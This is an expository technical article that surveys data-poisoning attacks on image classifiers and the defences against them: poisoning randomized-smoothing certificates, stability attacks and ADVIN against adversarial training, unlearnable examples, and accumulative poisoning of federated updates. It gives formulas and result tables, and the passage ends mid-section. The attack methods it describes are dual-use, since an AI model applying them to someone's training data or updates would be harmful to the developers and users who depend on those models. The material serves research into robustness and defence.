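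He and colleagues conclude that adversarial training is not enough, because the defended networks were still easier to fool than a network trained normally on clean data. But the proper comparison is with adversarial training on clean data, which they do not report. They also do not say how large the changes used in adversarial training were. A PGD change of 0.78% is about 2/255 for an image whose brightest pixel is at full brightness. This is surprisingly small, since networks trained at 8/255 usually classify around half of all images correctly under changes of 8/255. Either the poison severely weakened adversarial training or the defence was already weak. Stability attacks, which are designed to defeat adversarial training, provide better evidence on whether it is enough.

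The last row shows the most effective defence, which lowers the loss's curvature with respect to the input. He and colleagues present it as a new kind of training, although Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues had proposed the closely related CURE penalty in 2018. On ResNet-18, it lowered clean accuracy by ten points compared with the clean network. It did better on VGG-16, where clean accuracy was 80% and the smallest DeepFool change was 1.52%. This defence also lacks a clean-data comparison, so it may make any network more resistant without removing the poison's effect. No other group appears to have published a replication of the attack or tested the defence against it.

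### Randomized smoothing and the certified radius

A certificate guarantees that no change within a certain distance of an input can alter the model's answer, which avoids the uncertainty of testing with attacks. *Towards Evading the Limits of Randomized Smoothing* (2022) describes randomized smoothing as the dominant way to obtain certificates.

The method builds a new classifier g from an existing network f. To classify an image x, it adds random Gaussian noise η with standard deviation σ to every pixel value and asks which class f gives most often:

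g(x) = the class c for which P(f(x + η) = c) is largest

Let p_A be the probability of the most common class and p_B that of the next. The certified radius, in L2 distance, is then

R = (σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B))

where Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into the matching number of standard deviations on a bell curve. The formula covers the worst case, which is a flat boundary between two classes. If that boundary lies at distance d from the image, the noise stays on the correct side with probability Φ(d/σ), so p_A reveals d. No other shape of boundary with the same probabilities would allow a shorter move to change the majority.

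With σ = 0.25 and two classes, the radius is 0.58 when p_A is 99%, 0.32 when it is 90%, and 0.06 when it is 60%. The classifier gives the same answer in all three cases, so a poisoning attacker who makes f less consistent on noisy copies of the image can reduce the guarantee without changing the answer.

Nobody can calculate p_A exactly for a deep network, so the developer runs f on many noisy copies of the input and computes a cautious lower bound on p_A. According to *Machine Learning needs Better Randomness Standards* (2023), the usual setting leaves less than a 0.1% chance that an adversarial example exists within the stated radius. The guarantee is less useful for L∞ distance because, for some types of noise, the largest radius that smoothing can certify shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of the number of input values. A 224 × 224 image has 49 times as many values as a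 CIFAR-10 image, so that radius would be seven times smaller.

### Poisoning the certificate

In *How Robust are Randomized Smoothing based Defenses to Data Poisoning?*, Mehra, Kailkhura and colleagues (2020) alter only the training images of one target class, such as ships, and leave the labels unchanged. They choose the alterations that most reduce the class's average certified radius after the victim trains on the altered images. This is one optimization problem inside another, because changing the images also changes the weights that training produces. Mehra and colleagues approximate how the weights would respond and follow the resulting gradient, restarting the inner network from time to time so that the poison doesn't depend on one particular set of weights.

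The victim trains with a method intended to increase the certified radius. Gaussian augmentation trains on noisy images, MACER also rewards a larger radius directly, and SmoothAdv combines noise with adversarial training. The attacks used a poison budget of 0.1 on MNIST and 0.03, about 8/255, on CIFAR-10. With σ = 0.25, the results for the target class were:

| Dataset | Training method | Average radius, clean data | Average radius, poisoned data | Certified accuracy, clean data | Certified accuracy, poisoned data |
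|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Gaussian augmentation | 0.521 | 0.059 | 85.8% | 26.8% |
| CIFAR-10 | MACER | 0.593 | 0.379 | 83.8% | 72.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | SmoothAdv | 0.504 | 0.271 | 78.8% | 55.8% |
| MNIST | Gaussian augmentation | 0.896 | 0.325 | 98.9% | 72.0% |
| MNIST | MACER | 0.915 | 0.431 | 99.6% | 79.8% |
| MNIST | SmoothAdv | 0.896 | 0.672 | 99.2% | 93.2% |

Certified accuracy here is the share of images that the smoothed classifier gets right with a radius above zero. Mehra and colleagues' attack reduced the average radius by more than 30% in 11 of the 15 combinations of dataset, noise level and training method they tested, and by 25% to 27% in the other four. As a control, they faintly blended other images into the target class within the same poison budget. With Gaussian augmentation on CIFAR-10, this lowered the average radius only to 0.470.

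The largest reductions were hardly stealthy, since a developer who checked each class separately would surely notice that the classifier recognized only 27% of ships. Misclassified images count as having a radius of zero, so some of the fall in the average radius comes from lost accuracy. But the poison also weakened the guarantee for images that the model still classified correctly. Dividing the average by the share of correct images gives the average radius for those images alone. On CIFAR-10, this radius fell from about 0.61 to 0.22 with Gaussian augmentation and from 0.71 to 0.52 with MACER.

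The models also became easier to attack in practice. When Mehra and colleagues ran PGD against the smoothed CIFAR-10 classifier trained with Gaussian augmentation, poisoning reduced the average change needed to cause an error from 1.754 to 0.132. The poison therefore weakened the model itself, rather than only making its certificate more conservative.

### Why the certificate stays valid

As *Certified Robustness to Clean-Label Poisoning Using Diffusion Denoising* (2024) explains, randomized smoothing gives its guarantee for a fixed classifier. The proof uses only that network's answers on noisy images, so it holds regardless of the training data. If the poisoned network has a certified radius of 0.06, then, with the stated confidence, no change smaller than 0.06 can alter its answer. The attack reduces the certified radius but doesn't make the guarantee false, and a developer who calculates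 the radius will see the smaller value.

*Machine Learning needs Better Randomness Standards* describes an attack that tampers with the random numbers used for smoothing, which can make the calculated safe radius larger than the true one. The developer may then trust an answer that an attacker can still change within the supposedly safe radius.

Mehra and colleagues explain the shrinking radius with a linear example in one dimension, where the certified radius is the distance to the decision boundary. With equal numbers of examples in two classes and a squared loss, training puts the boundary halfway between the class averages. If those averages are 0.2 and 0.8, the boundary is at 0.5, and a test point at 0.2 has a radius of 0.3. Suppose an attacker moves every training point of the first class down by 0.1, away from the boundary. That class's average falls to 0.1 and the boundary moves to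 0.45, which is closer to the unchanged test point and reduces its radius to 0.25.

In this example, moving half of the points by 0.2 has the same effect as moving all of them by 0.1. Deep networks don't necessarily follow this rule, but Mehra and colleagues found that poisoning a small share of the data can be enough when the attacker targets only one test image. For each of five test images, they altered the 500 closest bird images (1% of the training set), using a larger poison budget of 0.06. The average certified radius of the five test images fell from 0.63 to 0.26.

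The poison also worked on larger networks and on training methods for which the attacker had not designed it. Penalizing large weights can reduce other kinds of poisoning, but on MNIST with σ = 0.5, a strong penalty lowered the average radius from 1.48 to 0.85 even without an attack. That is not far above the 0.73 that the poison produced without the penalty. Mehra and colleagues did not attack ImageNet because the optimization would have taken too much computation.

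### Certificates that cover the training data

*Deep Partition Aggregation* (2020) guarantees, for each test input, a minimum amount of training data that an attacker must change to alter the input's classification. The method divides the data into separate parts, trains a model on each and lets the models vote. Suppose 600 of 1,000 models vote for "ship" and 400 for "aeroplane". One altered image affects only one model, so it can switch at most one vote and reduce the lead of 200 by at most two. The attacker must therefore alter at least 100 images to remove the lead.

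Such a guarantee helps little against either of the main attacks. Deferred Poisoning needs a large share of the training images, and Mehra and colleagues usually altered every image in the target class, so the poison would reach almost every part of the data. The guarantee also covers only the model's answer for an unaltered test image, which can stay correct even as smaller changes to that image become enough to cause an error.

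*Certified Robustness to Data Poisoning in Gradient-Based Training* (2024) bounds all the weights that training could reach if an attacker changed a limited amount of data. It then uses those bounds to calculate a limit on the damage the attacker could do for any chosen goal, which in principle could be a loss of robust accuracy. *Abstract Gradient Training* (2025) provides similar bounds for small changes to the data and for unlimited changes to a few examples. The bounds in both papers don't understate the possible damage, but they can overstate it, so they may fail to certify a model that is resistant. *Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks Using Mixed-Integer Programming* (2026) calculates the worst possible attack exactly, but such exact methods generally become impractical for large networks.

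*A Certified Robustness Framework for Backdoor Poisoning Attacks using f-Divergences* (2026) notes that existing certified defences against poisoning mostly rely on simple randomization, such as training on random subsets or flipping labels at random. Its proposed framework allows richer descriptions of what an attacker can change and can use several kinds of randomization at once.

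## Can altered training data defeat adversarial training?

Deferred Poisoning makes an ordinarily trained network easier to fool, but a developer who expects attacks would normally use adversarial training. Early research, based almost entirely on clean accuracy, suggested that adversarial training was also a good defence against altered training data. Later experiments showed that poisoned data can reduce an adversarially trained model's resistance to attack while preserving or even improving its clean accuracy.

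### Adversarial training restores clean accuracy

Much of the early work concerned poisoned training data that ruins a model's accuracy on clean inputs. People may have good reasons to use it. In 2021, for example, Huang and colleagues proposed "unlearnable examples" to protect personal photographs. The owner alters each picture slightly before posting it, so that anyone who trains on it without permission gets a useless model.

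In *Adversarial Examples Make Strong Poisons*, Fowl, Chiang and colleagues (2021) altered every CIFAR-10 training image by at most 8/255 so that an existing network would misclassify it. For example, they might alter every dog image so that the network classified it as a cat, but keep the label "dog". A new network trained on the altered images learned to treat faint cat patterns as signs of a dog, so it classified real cats as dogs. Its accuracy on clean images was 7.3%, compared with 94.6% after training on clean data and 10% for random guessing. Adversarial training on the same altered images raised accuracy to 83.0%. None of the six other defences they tried, which included blurring the images and adding noise to the training gradients, reached 25%.

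Tao, Feng and colleagues (2021), in *Better Safe Than Sorry*, found the same pattern for six kinds of poison. They trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with a poison budget and a defence budget of 8/255, and measured clean accuracy:

| Poison | Ordinary training | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| None | 94.6% | 85.2% |
| Each image moved towards another class | 15.7% | 84.2% |
| Each image moved towards its own class | 61.4% | 86.7% |
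| One shared change per class, towards another class | 9.4% | 86.4% |
| One shared change per class, towards its own class | 13.6% | 83.2% |
| One random pattern per class | 10.1% | 84.6% |
| Changes produced by a trained neural network | 15.8% | 82.8% |

Training on randomly altered images gave little protection. Against the first poison in the table, it raised clean accuracy only from 15.7% to 17.3%. The defence therefore depends on searching for the worst change to each image.

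Adversarial training can help against poisoned data because its search can include the original data. Suppose a pixel's brightness is 100 on the 0-to-255 scale and the poison raises it to 108. Adversarial training with a defence budget of 8 searches between 100 and 116 for the value that gives the highest loss. That range includes the original 100, so a model that does well throughout it also does well on the original pixel. Tao and colleagues proved that, for any data, the average loss on the original data cannot exceed the adversarial loss on the poisoned data when the defence budget is at least as large as the poison budget.

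The theorem covers only unaltered inputs. Fowl and colleagues reported clean accuracy for their defended models. Tao and colleagues measured accuracy under attack only in a side experiment on SVHN, and then recommended further study. In one odd result from their CIFAR-10 table, adversarial training on images moved towards their own class gave slightly higher clean accuracy than adversarial training on clean data.

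### Poison that strengthens fragile features

The following year, Tao, Feng and colleagues (2022), in *Can Adversarial Training Be Manipulated By Non-Robust Features?*, introduced stability attacks, which are poisoning attacks meant to lower the robust accuracy of an adversarially trained model. The attacker looks for

max over poison P of E[ max over δ of L(θ_P, x + δ, y) ]

where θ_P are the weights that result from training on the poisoned data, and δ is the change that a later evasion attacker makes to a test input. The attacker cannot solve this problem directly, because every candidate poison would require a full training run. Tao and colleagues instead strengthen the non-robust features that are already in the data. They call such changes hypocritical, because they appear to help the learner.

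They explain the effect with a Gaussian model much like Tsipras and colleagues'. It has two equally common classes, +1 and −1. One strong feature has a mean of 1 in the positive class and −1 in the negative class. The other 300 features are weak, with means of 0.1 and −0.1. All the features vary independently with a standard deviation of 1/3, and the test budget is 0.2 for each.

Since every feature has the same variance, the best linear classifier for clean data weights each one by its mean. A typical positive example scores 1 × 1 + 300 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 4. The score's standard deviation is about 0.67, so the classifier is almost never wrong. An attacker can lower every feature by 0.2, reducing the strong one to 0.8 and each weak one to −0.1. The typical score is then 0.8 − 300 × 0.1 × 0.1 = −2.2, and the classifier is almost always wrong.

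Adversarial training with a defence budget of 0.2 accounts for this attack. In effect, it subtracts 0.2 from the size of each feature's mean and drops any feature that has nothing left. The strong feature keeps 0.8. The weak features have means of only 0.1, so the attacker can reverse them, and their best weight is zero. A negative weight would be no better, because the attacker would push those features the other way. The resulting classifier uses only the strong feature and is right about 99.9% of the time on clean data and 99.2% under attack.

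Suppose a poisoning attacker raises every mean by 0.2 in the direction of the correct class, so that in the training data the strong feature has a mean of 1.2 and the weak ones have means of 0.3. Adversarial training lowers each mean by 0.2, which returns them to their clean values of 1.0 and 0.1. It therefore produces the same fragile classifier as ordinary training on the clean data.

The table compares this with other poisons and budgets. Both accuracies come from the model's formulas and are for clean test examples, one before and one after an attack with a budget of 0.2.

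| Training data | Defence budget | Weight on strong feature | Weight on each weak feature | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 0 | 1.0 | 0.1 | Almost 100% | Under 0.1% |
| Clean | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0 | 99.9% | 99.2% |
| Every mean lowered by 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0 | 99.9% | 99.2% |
| Every mean raised by 0.2 | 0.2 | 1.0 | 0.1 | Almost 100% | Under 0.1% |
| Every mean raised by 0.2 | 0.25 | 0.95 | 0.05 | Almost 100% | About 4% |
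| Every mean raised by 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0 | 99.9% | 99.2% |

Lowering the means resembles the poison of Fowl and colleagues. It changes the means of the weak features from 0.1 to −0.1, which would ruin a normally trained model. It doesn't harm an adversarially trained model, because adversarial training ignores any feature whose mean is between −0.2 and 0.2. Raising the means makes the weak features just large enough that adversarial training keeps them.

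A defence budget of 0.3 removes the weak features again. In general, the defence budget must be at least the poison budget plus the mean of the weak features. A smaller budget leaves some weight on all 300 of them, and the row for 0.25 shows that raising the budget only halfway helps very little.

Tao and colleagues proved these results only for linear classifiers. Deep networks don't subtract a fixed amount from each feature, so the linear model explains the direction of the effect better than its size.

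### Why twice the poison budget is enough

Nobody knows how large the fragile features are in real images, so we can't calculate the smallest sufficient defence budget. Tao and colleagues proved that if the poison budget and the test budget are both ε, a defence budget of 2ε is enough for any data and any poison.

In the earlier pixel example, the poison raised the brightness from 100 to 108. At test time, an evasion attacker with a budget of 8 can move the original pixel to any value from 92 to 108. Training starts from the poisoned value, so a defence budget of 8 covers only 100 to 116 and misses 92 to 99. A defence budget of 16 covers 92 to 124, which includes every value the attacker can reach.

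The same holds for all pixels at once. If p is the poison added to an image x, then

max over ‖δ‖ ≤ 2ε of L(θ, x + p + δ, y) ≥ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(θ, x + δ, y)

because one of the changes allowed on the left is to remove p and then make any change allowed on the right. If training brings the left side down, the right side comes down with it. When the two attackers have different budgets, the same argument requires a defence budget equal to their sum.

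This guarantee covers the loss on the original training images, and the model must still generalize from those to new ones. It also helps only if training can reach a low loss at the larger budget, which is often hard. In *Fooling Adversarial Training with Inducing Noise*, Wang, Wang and Wang (2021) trained a ResNet-18 on clean CIFAR-10 images with several defence budgets. Raising the budget from 8/255 to 16/255 lowered clean accuracy from 85.1% to 67.9% and left robust accuracy at about 52%. At 32/255, clean accuracy fell to 34.5% and robust accuracy to 29.4%.

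### Stability attacks on image classifiers

Tao and colleagues poisoned real images by first training a ResNet-18 for ten epochs. They then used 100 steps of PGD on each training image to lower that network's loss, within a poison budget of 8/255, and left the labels unchanged. The poison worked best when they trained the first network adversarially with a small budget of 2/255, which leaves it using features that survive tiny changes but not large ones. An ordinary network relies on features so fragile that later adversarial training discards them even after the poison has strengthened them.

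They then trained new networks adversarially on the poisoned images with a defence budget of 8/255, and tested them with AutoAttack at 8/255:

| Dataset | Clean accuracy, clean data | Clean accuracy, poisoned data | Robust accuracy, clean data | Robust accuracy, poisoned data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 82.2% | 88.1% | 47.0% | 35.4% |
| CIFAR-100 | 56.2% | 62.2% | 24.3% | 18.7% |
| SVHN | 94.0% | 96.1% | 50.5% | 35.4% |
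| TinyImageNet | 49.3% | 55.9% | 18.5% | 12.5% |

The poison removed 23% to 32% of the robust accuracy on each of the four datasets, while clean accuracy rose. A developer who looked only at clean accuracy would prefer the poisoned model. These results are more reliable than those for Deferred Poisoning because they come from AutoAttack and include adversarial training on clean data as a comparison. On CIFAR-10, the drop in robust accuracy averaged 11.6 points over three runs, many times the variation between runs.

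The attacker does not need to know the victim's architecture. Poisoned training data made with a ResNet-18 lowered the accuracy of a WideResNet-28-10 under a twenty-step PGD attack from 53.9% to 41.1%, and four other architectures lost between 12 and 14 percentage points.

Earlier poisons reduced robust accuracy much less at the same budget. Tao and colleagues tested four of them on CIFAR-10, including unlearnable examples and the poison of Fowl and colleagues. Robust accuracy stayed between 44.8% and 47.3%, so adversarial training protects the model against both those poisons and later attacks.

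Tao and colleagues tested whether the poison works through non-robust features by repeating the relabelling experiment of Ilyas and colleagues, with random target classes and an adversarially trained model to guide the alterations. The new network's accuracy on normal test images shows how much predictive but fragile information the guiding model had passed on. Accuracy was 27.5% when the guiding model had been trained on clean data and 56.8% when it had been trained on poisoned data, as the theory predicts.

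In the Gaussian model, poisoning raises every mean by the poison budget and adversarial training subtracts the defence budget, so the result is the same as adversarial training on clean data with the difference between the two budgets. If the budgets are equal, the poison cancels the defence completely. On CIFAR-10 photographs, the cancellation is only partial. The poisoned network had 88.1% clean accuracy and 37.6% accuracy under twenty-step PGD. When Wang and colleagues trained on clean images, a defence budget of 2/255 gave 92.6% clean accuracy and 29.3% under PGD, and a budget of 4/255 gave 90.2% and 41.1%. By robust accuracy, the poisoned network therefore resembles one trained on clean data with a bit less than half the defence budget. The comparison is rough because the two groups trained their networks somewhat differently.

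### Training with a larger defence budget

Since the poison uses up part of the defence budget, the natural response is to increase it. Tao and colleagues tried this on poisoned CIFAR-10, along with several ways of altering the training images:

| Defence | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy (AutoAttack) |
|---|---|---|
| PGD training, 8/255 | 88.1% | 35.4% |
| The same, with random noise | 87.6% | 36.3% |
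| The same, with blurring | 84.0% | 40.1% |
| The same, with random patches removed | 88.3% | 37.6% |
| PGD training, 14/255 | 80.0% | 48.6% |
| TRADES, 12/255 | 79.6% | 47.8% |

A defence budget of 14/255, or 1.75 times the poison budget, restored robust accuracy to slightly above the 47.0% achieved by training on clean data with a budget of 8/255. Clean accuracy was about two points lower than with that clean-data training. The best defence budgets were all below the theoretical limit of 16/255.

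With the larger budget, the finished model resisted attacks as well as expected, which is what a developer mainly wants to know. The result does not show that the poisoned data had become as good as clean data, because Tao and colleagues do not report a comparison with clean data and a budget of 14/255.

Choosing the budget is harder for a developer who doesn't know the data is poisoned. Each candidate budget requires a full adversarial training run, and the developer needs clean images to compare the results. In the Gaussian model, the fragile classifier is almost always right under attack if the test examples are poisoned too. Their means are also 0.2 higher, so an attack with a budget of 0.2 only returns them to their original values. A developer who set aside part of a poisoned dataset for testing could therefore conclude that a defence budget of 0.2 was sufficient.

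*What Doesn't Kill You Makes You Robust(er)* (2021) adapts adversarial training to defend image classifiers against data poisoning and reports success against a variety of attacks. The defense is meant to make the trained model immune to the poison, which is a different goal from high accuracy under a later evasion attack.

### ADVIN and larger poison budgets

Wang and colleagues reported a far larger effect in 2021. Their poison, ADVIN, lowered a ResNet-18's accuracy on CIFAR-10 under twenty-step PGD from 51.7% to 0.6%. However, the poison could change each pixel by up to 32/255, about an eighth of the full brightness range and four times the defence budget. Clean accuracy also fell, from 85.1% to 56.5%, so this attack is much easier to notice than the stability attack.

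ADVIN teaches the model false associations between features and labels. The attacker assigns each class a fixed target, such as "deer" for every cat. She then repeats two steps:

1. Alter every training image, within the poison budget, so that her own network classifies it as the target class.
2. Train that network adversarially to predict the target class for the altered images.

The attacker stops when the network assigns 99% of the altered images to their target classes. Because the network is adversarially trained, a cat image altered to be classified as a deer gains deer features that adversarial training will not discard. The attacker publishes the image with its correct label, "cat". A victim's model trained on such images learns to treat robust deer features as evidence of a cat and then misclassifies real deer.

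Wang and colleagues tested simpler versions of the method to find out which parts matter. Poison made with an ordinarily trained network had almost no effect on adversarial training, even at 32/255. Poison made with an adversarially trained network lowered robust accuracy to around 30%, but only if all images of a class had the same target. Choosing targets at random, or choosing the easiest or hardest target for each image, had little effect. The repeated training in step 2 lowered robust accuracy further, from 31.4% to 0.6%.

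The damage does not show up in the victim's training figures. With ADVIN, accuracy on adversarially altered training images exceeded 95%, compared with about 70% on clean data.

Raising the defence budget to 16/255 undid most of the harm, even though that is only half the poison budget. Robust accuracy rose to 44.3%, about eight points below the result with clean data at the same defence budget, while clean accuracy was almost the same for both, at about 67%. Under the theorem, guaranteed resistance would require a budget of 32/255 + 8/255 = 40/255, which is impractical because training on clean data already went badly at 32/255. The 16/255 budget reduces accuracy less than the guaranteed one would, but a developer would still lose about 18 points of clean accuracy.

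### Robust unlearnable examples

Adversarial training defeats ordinary unlearnable examples, so Fu and colleagues designed a stronger version in 2022, called robust error-minimizing noise or REM. As Zhang, Song and colleagues (2023) explain in *Assessing Vulnerabilities of Adversarial Learning Algorithm through Poisoning Attacks*, the attacker trains a network to solve three nested problems:

min over θ of E[ min over p of max over δ of L(θ, x + p + δ, y) ]

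Here p is the poison and δ is the change that the victim's adversarial training makes to the poisoned image. The attacker chooses p to keep the loss low even after the victim adds δ to raise it. The victim's model fits these images easily and learns the poison instead of the image's original content.

The attacker's poison budget has to be larger than the defence budget she expects. Zhang and colleagues point out that she cannot change the images after publishing them, so the poison becomes less effective the more a victim later raises the defence budget.

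Fu and colleagues wanted to lower clean accuracy and did not measure robust accuracy. Tao and colleagues measured it on CIFAR-10, using REM's default settings and a defence budget of 8/255. Accuracy under AutoAttack was 33.1%, while clean accuracy was 85.6%, higher than after training on clean data. At this defence budget, REM thus acted as a stability attack, although it was meant to make data useless. Tao and colleagues' own poison lowered robust accuracy to 32.8% in the same comparison, after they had added a technique that REM also uses. Their poison took 36 minutes to make, compared with about 22 hours for REM.

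### Entangled features

The theorem that protects clean accuracy requires only that the defence budget be at least as large as the poison budget. In *Is Adversarial Training Really a Silver Bullet for Mitigating Data Poisoning?*, Wen, Zhao and colleagues (2023) present an attack, EntF, that lowers the clean accuracy of adversarially trained models even when this condition holds. EntF makes images of different classes produce similar, or "entangled", features inside a network.

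*A Survey on Unlearnable Data* (2025) describes two versions of the attack, EntF-push and EntF-pull. Both use the centroid of each class, which is the average of its features in a reference network. EntF-push moves every image's features away from the centroid of its own class, and EntF-pull moves them towards the centroid of the nearest other class. In the example that accompanies Wen and colleagues' published code, the poison budget is 8/255 and the reference network is adversarially trained with a budget of 4/255.

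EntF is consistent with the theorem, which guarantees that the loss on clean images is no higher than the adversarial loss on the poisoned ones. This bound is useful only when training makes the adversarial loss small. If the classes overlap, no classifier can separate them well, so the adversarial loss stays high and the model may perform badly on clean images without violating the bound. The stability attack instead strengthens features, which makes the training images easier to classify and produces a model with high clean accuracy.

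Wen and colleagues report that EntF also works when the defence budget is higher, when the attacker alters only part of the data, and when the defence is adapted to the attack. This kind of damage is easier to discover, though, because an ordinary test shows the drop in clean accuracy.

The survey also describes more recent work on unlearnable data. One method, DH, hides recognizable images in the training pictures because common alterations, such as those used in data augmentation, destroy the fine noise that older methods add. Research on another method, PUE, found that slightly changing the weights of a network trained on unlearnable data can restore its performance. Both concern how well the model performs its task and have no direct bearing on its resistance to later attacks.

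### Stickers and small fractions of the data

An attacker can also use changes that the defence does not cover. Zhang and colleagues attach a small, visible sticker to every training image to lower both clean and robust accuracy. If the sticker moves a pixel from 40 to 200, adversarial training with a budget of 8 can bring it back only to 192. The original picture is then far outside the range that training considers, so neither theorem applies. Wang and colleagues found something similar when they confined ADVIN to a patch of 16 × 16 pixels, a quarter of each CIFAR-10 image. Robust accuracy was 0.8%, about as low as when the poison covered the whole image.

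Zhang and colleagues' other attack alters only a small fraction of the training images, all from one class, and tries to change the model's prediction for a single chosen test image. It uses gradient matching, in which the attacker computes the direction the weights would move if the victim trained on the chosen image with the wrong label. The attacker then alters those training images, keeping their correct labels, so that training on them moves the weights in nearly the same direction.

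Adversarial training disrupts this plan because the victim changes the images again before computing the gradient. To counter this, the attacker makes the poison with an adversarially trained network and chooses alterations that already have a high loss. The victim's search for a higher-loss version then changes those images less, so their gradient stays closer to the one the attacker intended.

According to Zhang and colleagues, poisoning can make the model misclassify the chosen image unaltered only if the poison budget is larger than the defence budget. A smaller poison budget may still be enough if an evasion attacker later alters that image. Either way, the attack targets one image and is meant to leave overall performance unchanged, so an average over the test set would barely show it.

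### Why the effects differ so much

The main attacks differ in how far they change the images, how many they change, and what they are meant to harm:

| Attack | Poison budget | Share of training images altered | Measure harmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stability attack (Tao and colleagues) | 8/255 | All | Robust accuracy |
| ADVIN | 32/255 | All | Clean and robust accuracy |
| REM | Larger than the expected defence budget | All | Clean accuracy by design, robust accuracy in Tao and colleagues' test |
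| EntF | No larger than the defence budget | All or part | Clean accuracy |
| Sticker | Large changes to a few pixels | All | Clean and robust accuracy |
| Gradient matching | Larger than the defence budget, unless someone also alters the test image | A small fraction of one class | The answer for one test image |

The poison budget explains much of the gap between 35% and 0.6% robust accuracy. Tests of ordinary unlearnable examples with ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 show its effect. With a poison budget of 8/255, Tao and colleagues found no loss of robust accuracy under twenty-step PGD. Wang and colleagues, who apparently used 32/255, found that it fell from 51.7% to 13.3%. A poison four times as large as the defence budget can put the original image entirely outside the range that adversarial training covers.

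The results also depend on which features the poison uses. The stability attack strengthens patterns that truly predict the label, so the model still classifies clean images well. ADVIN attaches robust features to the wrong labels, so the model does worse even on clean images.

Both attacks share a weakness in that they must poison nearly all of the training data. The next table gives accuracy under twenty-step PGD on CIFAR-10 when part of the training set is clean. The "clean part only" columns show the accuracy if the developer discards the poisoned images.

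| Share of clean images | Stability attack, clean part only | Stability attack, all images | ADVIN, clean part only | ADVIN, all images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | – | 37.6% | – | 0.6% |
| 20% | 38.0% | 43.7% | 35.2% | 37.9% |
| 40% | 45.0% | 47.0% | 42.6% | 44.5% |
| 60% | 47.2% | 49.2% | 46.7% | 48.7% |
| 80% | 49.8% | 50.6% | 49.5% | 51.6% |
| 100% | 50.6% | 50.6% | 51.7% | 51.7% |

When 80% of the images are clean, neither attack has any real effect. Even 20% clean images raise robust accuracy under ADVIN from 0.6% to 37.9%, probably because they contradict the false associations that the model learns from the poisoned ones. In every mixture, the developer did better keeping the poisoned images than discarding them. An attacker who wants to lower robust accuracy across the whole test set therefore needs to control almost the entire dataset, which is realistic mainly when she supplies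 it.

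## What can an attacker do who controls the gradients?

A poisoning attacker who can only change images depends on the victim's code to turn them into gradients, so she can cause only weight changes that some set of images would produce. An attacker who sends gradients directly can push the weights in any direction. She usually has the best opportunity to do this in federated learning.

### Federated learning and false updates

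In each round of federated learning, the server sends the current weights to some or all of the participants, or clients. Each client trains the model briefly on its own data and returns either its new weights or the gradient it computed. The server combines these updates, usually by taking a weighted average:

w = Σₙ (|Dₙ| / |D|) · wₙ

Here wₙ stands for the weights from client n, |Dₙ| is the number of training examples that client has, and |D| is the total for all clients. The server then sends out the new weights, and the next round begins.

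False updates are harder to inspect than false images. A person can look at a suspicious photograph, but an update is a list of numbers, about 11 million for a ResNet-18. The server can't repeat the client's computation because it doesn't have the client's data. Honest updates also differ from one another because the clients hold different data, so an unusual update does not prove that anyone is cheating. The numbers in an update can also be as large as the sender wants unless the server imposes a limit, whereas a pixel has to lie between 0 and 255.

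### How one update changes the loss

Suppose the server keeps some clean validation data to monitor the model. As noted earlier, a training step with gradient g and learning rate η changes the loss on such data by approximately

−η · (∇L_val · g)

where ∇L_val is the gradient of the validation loss with respect to the weights, and the dot multiplies matching entries and adds the results. Take a model with two weights, a learning rate of 0.1 and a validation gradient of (1, 0). A batch with the gradient (2, 1) gives a dot product of 2, so the loss falls by 0.2. A batch with the gradient (−2, 1) gives −2, and the loss rises by 0.2.

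The obvious attack is to send a gradient that points against the validation gradient, but it has to be very large to do much damage in one step. If the attacker uses many smaller steps, accuracy declines gradually, and someone monitoring it can stop training and restore an earlier copy of the model.

### Accumulative poisoning

*Accumulative Poisoning Attacks on Real-time Data* (Pang, Yang and colleagues, 2021) describes an attacker who first sends a long run of small updates. These barely change the model's accuracy but make it sensitive to one later batch, called the trigger batch. When the model trains on that batch, its accuracy collapses in a single step.

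A hypothetical model with one weight, a, shows how this is possible. Suppose its validation loss is ½a² and its loss on the trigger batch is ½(a − 1)². The gradients are a and a − 1. At a = −0.5 their product is 0.75, so training on the trigger batch lowers the validation loss. At a = 0.5 their product is −0.25, so training on the same batch raises it. The validation loss is 0.125 at both points, so an attacker who moves the weight from −0.5 to 0.5 makes the batch harmful without changing the loss that the server monitors.

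In a real network, the attacker makes the total update in each round equal to

G + λ · ∇( ∇L_val · ∇L_trigger )

where G is the honest gradient. The server subtracts this update from the weights, as in ordinary training. The first term therefore keeps the model accurate, while the second lowers the dot product between the validation and trigger gradients until they point against each other. The constant λ sets the balance, and 0.02 worked well in the experiments.

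Pang and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 to 83.38% accuracy over 40 epochs on clean CIFAR-10 images. After another 1,000 steps with false updates, accuracy was still 82.09%. One step on the trigger batch, which contained only clean, correctly labelled images, then cut accuracy to 27.66%. A direct attack with one poisoned batch and no preparation lowered it from 83.38% to 72.07%.

Both results depend on gradient clipping, a common safeguard in which the server shrinks any gradient longer than a set limit to exactly that limit. The next table gives the lowest accuracy that each attack reached after its final step, across the strengths that Pang and colleagues tried:

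| Clipping limit (L2 length) | Direct attack | Accumulative attack |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10.2% | 11.2% |
| 10 | 70.2% | 21.2% |
| 1 | 83.1% | 61.9% |
| 0.1 | 83.7% | 76.6% |

If gradients aren't clipped, the attacker needs no preparation, because one enormous gradient reduces the model to guessing. With clipping, the direct attack quickly becomes harmless, but the accumulative attack still works because it spreads the damage over many small updates. A clipping limit of 0.1 prevents most of this damage. Strict clipping also shrinks legitimate gradients, so the model learns more slowly.

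To carry out the attack, the attacker has to know the trigger batch in advance or supply it herself, because every preparatory update depends on its gradient. If she controls only some of the clients, she also has to know what updates the honest ones are sending, so that she can choose updates that bring the total to the one she wants. A poisoned trigger batch lowered accuracy to 34.4% after 200 preparatory steps, whereas a clean one lowered it only to 41.7% after 500.

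The attacker here weakens the model's resistance to a later training batch. Pang and colleagues measured accuracy only on unaltered test images, so they did not test whether the prepared model was easier to fool with altered ones. The attack differs from a backdoor, which someone triggers by changing an input to the finished model.

### Accumulative poisoning with images alone

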